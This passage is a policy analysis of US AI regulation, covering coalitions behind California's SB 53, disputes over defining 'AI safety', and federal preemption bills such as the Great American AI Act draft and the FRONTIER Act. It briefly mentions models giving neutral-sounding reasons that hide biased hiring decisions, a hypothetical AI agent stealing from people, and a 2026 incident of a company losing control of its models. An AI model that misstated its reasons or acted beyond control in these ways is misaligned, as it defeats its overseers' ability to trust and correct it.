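Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas offered a more practical case for cooperation in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons without settling which reason is right. For example, two people may both want to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, one because an engineer might discover that a model helps people make weapons, and the other because the engineer might discover that it rejects women's job applications.

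The coalition behind SB 53 was an agreement of this kind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than 50 supporters in September 2025. They included groups that focus on catastrophic risks, such as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and Redwood Research, and the AI developer Anthropic. The list also included the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU California, a council of iron workers, the privacy group Oakland Privacy, and several groups that campaign for children's safety. One of the bill's three sponsors, Economic Security California Action, works mainly on economic policy.

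These groups backed the bill even though it did nothing about discrimination or layoffs. The labour federation later sponsored SB 951, the state's law on AI layoffs, so supporting a narrow safety law did not stop it from pursuing its own cause. This is limited evidence against the idea that the two camps must compete, because adding a name to a list takes much less effort than lobbying for a bill for months. The committee also warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after late amendments.

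People who agree that companies should test their models often disagree about what to test for, and a law has to specify it. For example, SB 53's whistleblower section protects an engineer who reports a catastrophic risk but not one who reports bias. The unions and privacy groups that supported the bill accepted a definition of catastrophic risk that left out their main concerns. The drafters and critics of the EU's Code of Practice agreed that developers should assess serious risks, but disagreed about which ones.

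### Who gets to define "AI safety"?

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term that different groups share although each means something different by it. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as part of making systems safe, while SB 1047 focused on mass casualties and huge financial losses. Wang notes that a model could be safe by one standard and unsafe by the other. At the UK's 2023 summit, Vice President Kamala Harris used this ambiguity to challenge the hosts' emphasis on extinction. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

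Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, wants different names for the work of preventing extinction and the work of making banks' lending software fair. He says in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) that these are separate problems and that it is wiser to think about them separately. He also suspects that some people who work on bias are broadening the term "AI safety" to undermine work on extinction. Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that safety had always had a broad meaning and that the UK government had tried to narrow it.

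Yudkowsky's distinction makes sense for statutes, but the technical work overlaps more than he allows. Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased hiring decisions, and that researchers could correct the bias once they looked at the models' internal calculations. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI also need to know when a model's stated reasons are not its real ones. Nelson's broad definition encourages the two groups to share such work, but it doesn't help a legislator decide which company should do what.

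### The "woke AI" warning

Albergotti's article appeared in March 2024, shortly after Google's Gemini image generator depicted America's founding fathers as Black. Someone who had attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee told him that a broad definition of AI safety mixed political subjects such as content moderation with less political ones such as bioweapons. The person feared that conservatives would come to see all AI safety as "woke AI". The new US AI Safety Institute seemed to face this risk because its mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

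Albergotti agreed with the warning. He compared the situation to asking the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm, to also fight discrimination and retrain laid-off workers. The comparison supports separate agencies, but separation requires that another agency handle the other problems. The United States can give the safety agency a narrow job because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles discrimination.

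President Trump's return to office in January 2025 tested the warning. In his first week he ordered that American AI be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future through "hand-wringing about safety". Three days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

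In March, *Wired* reported that new instructions to scientists working with the American institute had dropped references to AI safety and fairness and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre remained responsible for testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

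Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* followed in July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour. Under the order, an attempt to correct what counts as bias under discrimination law may itself be bias. The two meanings of bias conflict when a developer changes a model to produce more equal results between groups, but a developer that makes its model treat identical applicants alike should satisfy both.

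Members of Congress are divided along similar lines. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* describes wide agreement that AI should be factual and impartial, but no such agreement on how to measure or correct bias. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, alleged that political bias at the foundation that runs Wikipedia could affect AI systems, while Democrats objected to the administration's "anti-woke" agenda for AI.

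### Did narrowing protect safety work?

Events in the United States partly support the warning. The administration's AI Action Plan, also published in July 2025, kept work that officials could describe as security but dropped work on fairness. It told the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and to invest in research on understanding and controlling AI, but also to delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its main guide to AI risk.

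But the hostility had other causes besides bias. Vance attacked safety itself, and Lutnick objected to regulation in general. Technology companies and investors fiercely opposed SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, though neither contained general rules on biased software. A narrow definition can protect safety work from the charge that it is "woke", but not from opposition by companies that want to avoid the cost of complying.

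The British case is harder to judge. The institute kept testing frontier models after it changed its name, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million research programme on keeping advanced AI under control. It might have done the same under its old name, because the Labour government that narrowed its work already supported the institute. The change may have made cooperation with Washington easier, but nobody knows how Washington would have treated an institute that also studied bias.

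In both countries, narrowing mainly hurt work on bias. Neither government gave another body a similar budget and access to frontier models to study discrimination. Separating the two causes may have helped safety work survive a hostile administration, but it left work on bias with less support just as federal agencies were dropping disparate-impact enforcement.

### Which harms worry the public?

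Jobs have become the most politically promising of these subjects. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 70% of Americans said advances in AI were likely to decrease the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. In the same poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. That question did not mention a particular harm, so supporters of narrow and broad laws can both cite the result.

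People also worry about bias when a pollster asks about it directly. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 56% were extremely or very concerned about AI causing job losses, and 55% about bias in decisions made by AI. Pew put the same questions to about 1,000 AI experts. They were just as concerned about bias as the public, but only 25% were extremely or very concerned about job losses.

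Poll comparisons between catastrophe and immediate harms depend heavily on the question's wording. In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, people thought existential risks much less likely than immediate harms but rated the impact of both about the same. Catastrophe will therefore look like a minor concern in a poll about how likely each harm is, but not in one about how bad it would be.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested which messages about AI risk could move people to act. Among 1,063 respondents, messages about jobs and children had the most potential, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 may have changed that by giving people a real example of a company losing control of its models.

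These results suggest that campaigners for a frontier law might win more public support by making it cover jobs too, as Alex Bores did in his plan for Congress. But the subject could also divide legislators. Among speeches in the 33 parliaments that took a clear view of AI's effect on work, about nine in ten by radical-left parties described a threat. Conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described an opportunity in 80% to 86% of theirs. Party lines on AI and jobs are less firm in the United States, where Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has joined Democrats on bills about AI's effects on workers.

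## What changes when a federal law would override state laws?

SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks and leaves California free to regulate hiring software and layoffs. A federal law with the same narrow scope might not leave states that freedom, because Congress can override state law (called preemption). Job applicants and workers keep their state protections if Congress overrides only state frontier AI laws, but they can lose them if it also overrides other state laws without replacing their protections, even if the bill doesn't mention applicants or workers.

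### Floors, ceilings and gaps

The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, so states can require employers to pay more. A ceiling stops states from going further than Congress did. For example, states may not add their own safety requirements to the federal ones for some medical devices.

Congress can also bar states from regulating something without regulating it itself. In 1978 it let airlines set their own fares and barred states from regulating those fares. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in July 2025 would have had a similar effect. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that it would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing".

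A federal law that covers more harms can leave people with less protection if it sets a ceiling, meaning that states can't require more. Suppose a federal bill required frontier developers to run one simple bias test and barred states from adding anything on AI discrimination. The bill would cover more harms than SB 53, but a job applicant in Illinois could lose a state law that doesn't require her to prove that an employer meant to discriminate. She would be better off if the federal bill covered only catastrophe. If the same bias test were a floor, which states could add to, she could only gain from it. People who want a federal AI law to cover discrimination therefore need to know how it would limit state laws before they ask for it.

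Congress can also take over the regulation of how AI models are developed and leave the regulation of their use to the states. The Great American AI Act draft takes this approach, and much of the argument about it is over whether anyone can distinguish development from use.

### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump acted against state AI laws before Congress had agreed on a replacement. On 11 December 2025, he signed an order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Days earlier, Congress had left a similar override out of its annual defence bill.

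A president cannot cancel a state law by order. Trump's order instead told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a recommendation for a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, and the White House released a framework for such a law in March 2026, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

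The order's main example of a bad state law was Colorado's 2024 act, which was about discrimination, not frontier safety. The order warned that the act "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. But the act defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, and the order's quotation starts just after "unlawful".

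The missing word matters because ordinary discrimination law lets an employer justify a gap in selection rates when it reflects who is qualified. If a hiring tool correctly picked 50 qualified people from one group and 25 from another, Colorado would not have required the tool to rate unqualified people as qualified. The order's complaint would be fair against a law that demanded equal selection rates. A company might also have equalised its results to avoid a lawsuit, though existing civil rights law creates that risk too.

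Trump's instructions for the federal law protected some state rules, including those on child safety and state governments' own use of AI, but not those on discrimination or jobs.

### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill for comment before introducing it. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Bullock describes the draft as a trade in which Obernolte accepted real duties for AI companies and Trahan accepted broad preemption.

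The federal bill's safety duties come largely from laws in California, New York and Illinois. According to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Frontier developers would report serious incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, usually within 15 days. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

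The draft's definition of catastrophic risk is close to SB 53's, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that it drops the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. The definition would therefore cover the AI agent that steals $12,000 from each of 100,000 people, because their losses could be added together. Biased hiring and lost jobs would still fall outside it, because the harm must be death, serious injury or property damage.

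Auditors would have more power than in Illinois. CAISI would license them, and every six months they would judge whether a large developer's precautions were adequate, as well as whether it had followed its own plan. But Bullock notes that the draft is unclear about what happens if an auditor finds the precautions inadequate. A developer that hired an auditor and handed over its records might not have to act on the auditor's advice.

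Both the safety duties and the preemption would end after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Developers would have a year to arrange their first audit, which leaves time for only four or five rounds of audits. If Congress did not renew the law, states could presumably enforce their old laws again, since preemption suspends a state law without repealing it. States would still have lost three years in which they might have passed new ones.

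### The workforce provisions

Most of the draft's title on the workforce is aimed at producing information. Its main duty for employers would add to the WARN Act, a 1988 federal law that already requires many employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. If AI was a "substantial factor" in the layoffs, the notice would also have to describe the AI and how the employer uses it, estimate the percentage of job losses due to AI, and list any efforts to retrain people beforehand.

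Workers would therefore get a better explanation but no extra time. The percentage would often be a guess. An insurer that reduces its staff by not replacing claims clerks who leave would file nothing.

Other provisions would do more to measure that kind of loss:

- The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would add questions on AI to their regular surveys within a year.
- A research hub in the Department of Labor would analyse AI's effects on work and plan for different scenarios.
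- A pilot programme would track how people move between jobs in at least 15 occupations that are sensitive to AI.
- AI developers and the companies that use their models could share anonymised data on workplace use, but would not have to.

The department would also publish yearly employment forecasts for the sensitive occupations, looking two, four and eight years ahead. Each forecast would give a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, and the department would later check whether actual employment fell inside it. If the forecasts were well calibrated, this would happen for about nine of 15 occupations. Few official forecasts are this easy to check, and a student choosing a course could see how often earlier ones had been wrong.

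The draft offers displaced workers very little money. It calls for a study, within 12 months, of a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program" modelled on past government aid for people who lost jobs to foreign trade. Another report would review unemployment insurance, portable benefits and the tax code. The draft also includes grants and scholarships for AI education, and up to eight centres at community and technical colleges. Laid-off workers might eventually take courses at these centres, but the draft would not cover their living expenses while they studied.

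These provisions bind employers or federal agencies and don't depend on the safety duties, so Congress could pass them in a separate labour bill without changing the rules for frontier developers.

### Testing the exception for use

The draft would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model is ready for release. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says states could still regulate the distribution, offering and use of AI, and could enforce general laws on civil rights, labour and privacy.

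Colorado's SB 26-189 shows why this line is hard to apply. If a vendor fine-tunes a language model to rank job applicants and sells the tool to a retailer, the vendor must tell the retailer about the tool's limitations, the types of data used to train it, and its known risks, which would include any known bias.

There is a good argument that this duty would survive, because the vendor hands over the documents as part of the sale and can write down what it knows without changing how it trains the model.

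But Trahan's office says the draft would displace California's AB 2013, which also requires only disclosure, in this case that developers post summaries of their training data. If publishing a summary counts as development, Colorado's rule on describing training data probably does too. Her office also expects the draft to displace part of a California law that requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video. The sponsors evidently do not limit "development" to rules on how a company trains its model.

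Bullock thinks the draft would "almost certainly" displace Colorado's law and some of California's rules on automated decisions. He expects courts to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred states from adding to the rules for slaughterhouses, and California argued that it was only regulating sales. The court struck down the ban as applied to slaughterhouses because in practice it was an order to them. A state rule that a developer can obey only by retraining its model might fail in the same way.

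That reasoning does not apply to most of Colorado's law. The retailer's duties to notify applicants, explain rejections and offer human review are clearly rules on use, and courts can often strike down part of a statute and keep the rest. Colorado would probably keep the retailer's duties and lose the rule on training data. Courts could either uphold or strike down the requirement to disclose known bias. A large retailer could still demand the information in its contract, but a small one might have to accept what the vendor offered.

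A stricter rule would be easier to challenge. If a state required developers to test models for bias before release and publish the results, the testing would fall within the draft's definition of development. The state might instead require the same test the day after release, but employers could already be using the model when the results came out.

The applicant could still sue the retailer under civil rights law. But she might have less evidence, because the draft makes it unclear whether the documents that would help her prove her case would still be available.

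### The sponsors' case

Obernolte and Trahan argued in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for Bloomberg Government, that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough" because developers build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50. Most states have no frontier safety law, so a federal one would give their residents a protection they lack.

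The federal government can also do things that a state can't easily do. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million now. California expected to spend about $2 million a year enforcing SB 53. Bullock also values the power to write detailed rules. He says xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" safety framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. The draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum standard, but it might not set a high one. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

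State attorneys general would help enforce the federal rules and could choose to receive the confidential reports. They could therefore sue developers even if the federal administration lost interest in enforcing the rules.

The argument that a federal law would fix a patchwork of state laws is weaker. The three frontier laws have nearly the same definitions and duties, partly because New York rewrote its law to match California's. State laws on automated decisions differ much more. For example, Illinois prohibits discriminatory effects in employment, while Colorado requires notices and explanations in many fields. But the sponsors say they want to preserve state rules on how AI is used, which vary the most, so a company that operates in every state would still have to follow different rules in Illinois and Colorado.

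### The objections

Opponents mostly objected to overriding state laws in exchange for federal safety duties, not to the duties themselves. On 18 June, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and more than 130 other organisations and individuals sent congressional leaders a letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). The signatories praised the workforce training and transparency rules but called the preemption "the heart of this proposal". They said Congress could pass the parts they supported without it.

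They listed harms that the draft's safety duties leave out:

- chatbots that hold sexualised conversations with children or push them towards suicide;
- deepfake pornography made without the consent of the people it shows;
- biased results in hiring and medical care.

Leaving a harm out of a federal law does not by itself stop states from addressing it. The letter's signatories make a more important claim, that the exception for use would not protect state laws that address the harm. They argue that developers can prevent dangerous behaviour only through training, so a company can describe almost any rule on a model's behaviour as a rule on development. They give the example of software that denies loans because of race.

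The lending example is only partly convincing. A lender that rejects people because of race breaks general discrimination laws, which the draft would leave alone. The argument is stronger for defects that only the developer can fix. Arkansas, for instance, requires self-driving cars to be able to cross railway tracks safely. The manufacturer may have to train its software differently to comply, even though this looks like a rule on using a car.

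The signatories also warn that preemption "does not have to win in court to win". A state attorney general with a small budget may drop a case rather than spend years arguing about the word "development". The xAI lawsuit gives this fear some support. Colorado agreed not to enforce its 2024 act while the case was pending, then replaced the act before any judge ruled on it.

The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union were blunter in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, answering the draft with "Hard no" and calling it a giveaway to the industry "at the expense of American workers". The draft would probably not affect state laws on AI layoffs, because those laws bind employers, so workers would lose less than the presidents suggest, though they would not gain much either. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and other groups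 make a more precise demand in a statement published by the Economic Policy Institute. They want federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling" because a fixed set of rules will become outdated as AI changes.

Groups that focus on catastrophic risk also opposed the draft, even though its safety duties were like those they had campaigned for. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would turn the current floor into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Both also defended state laws on other harms. Preemption had given the two camps a reason to work together, which SB 53 had not.

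Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He would accept federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports if they replaced only state rules on the same subjects. He thinks most of the AI safety community would then support the bill or stay neutral.

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors came close to that exchange seven weeks later, on 23 July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They had developed it from the frontier part of the draft, and it has no workforce provisions. In the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Peters called it "a targeted bill", and his colleague Suhas Subramanyam said Congress needed something that could "actually pass". Wiener and Bores had made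 much the same choice in California and New York.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) returns to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, including the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. But it makes an important improvement by requiring developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so it did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which the federal bill probably would have covered.

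The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. These orders would be the federal government's only way to restrict a model on those grounds. In June the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model, a step that Bullock criticises as improvised and possibly unlawful.

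The bill would require the largest developers to have a licensed auditor judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It doesn't define "benefits", so an auditor could count the money companies save by replacing clerks, while the clerks' lost wages would not count as a catastrophic risk. That may be acceptable in a test for disasters, but a favourable audit would not show that the model is good for society overall.

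The preemption is much narrower than in the June draft. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois.

The table shows how both texts would apply to six kinds of state rule. The answers are interpretations, since no court has considered either text.

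| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish a plan for catastrophic risk | Displaced | Displaced |
| Vendors tell employers about a tool's known bias | Disputed | Probably survives |
| Developers test models for bias before release | Probably displaced | Probably survives |
| Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect | Survives | Survives |
| Employers report layoffs caused by AI | Survives | Survives |
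| Developers may not punish staff who report a catastrophic danger | Uncertain | Probably survives |

The FRONTIER Act would probably let states require bias testing, but its wording is loose. It allows states to regulate the use of AI through civil rights and other laws, "provided that no substantive obligations are imposed on developers" over the training, evaluation or release of a model. A developer could cite that condition against a state rule on bias testing. The better reading is that the condition limits only the exception for civil rights and other laws. A bias test doesn't need that exception, because it falls outside the three areas where the bill would override state law.

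The clause on incident reporting is a bigger risk. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not clearly limit them to catastrophic ones. It also applies to anyone who builds an AI model, including a small vendor of hiring software. Colorado's 2024 act would have required vendors to report discrimination to the attorney general. If a state revived that requirement, a vendor could argue that discrimination was a safety incident and that federal law therefore overrode the state's rule. Most people wouldn't call a biased ranking a safety incident, but some campaigners have long argued that bias is a safety problem. Adding the word "catastrophic" to the clause would rule out the vendor's argument.

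The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the June draft's, but it has no end date, while the June draft's would have ended after three years. If the Act's safety rules became outdated, states could not add to them until Congress acted.

### The other federal proposals

In September, Stan reported that Senate negotiators wanted AI companies to owe a duty of care, which would demand more than publishing plans. They also wanted power to block unsafe models, in return for overriding state AI laws. The effect on discrimination law would depend on how the override was worded. An override of every state AI law would remove Illinois's ban on discriminatory hiring software as well as its frontier law.

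Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed a broader framework on 7 October. Federal experts would write standards for AI-enabled cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and AI that improves itself. No covered model could be sold until an independent audit confirmed that it met those standards. One of her six principles adds "support for workers and human oversight of consequential AI" and protections for children, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

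Human oversight could help someone whom software has wrongly rejected, but it is not the same as a ban on discrimination. A manager who approves each rejection may never notice that the software rejects women more often.

| Proposal | Catastrophe | Discrimination | Jobs | State law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Safety plans, incident reports and licensed auditors | No new rule; general civil rights law stays | Layoff notices, data, forecasts and studies | No state rules on model development for three years | Discussion draft; the frontier part became H.R. 9925 |
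| FRONTIER Act, July | Similar duties, plus emergency orders to suspend a model | No new rule | No new rule | No added state duties on three catastrophic-risk subjects, with no end date | Introduced and sent to two House committees |
| Senate draft, September | Duty of care and power to block unsafe models | Not among the headline terms | Not among the headline terms | Override of state AI laws | Under negotiation when reported |
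| Cantwell framework, October | Federal standards and an audit before release | Human oversight of consequential AI | Support for workers | Not among the six principles | A set of principles, not a bill |

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined his own legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures go well beyond the FRONTIER Act in guarding against catastrophe, but they do not cover hiring software or layoffs.

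None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action on H.R. 9925 since it was introduced and referred to committee on the same day. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing after the Democrats' gains in the November elections, but thinks the new Congress could agree on a federal standard with tougher oversight.
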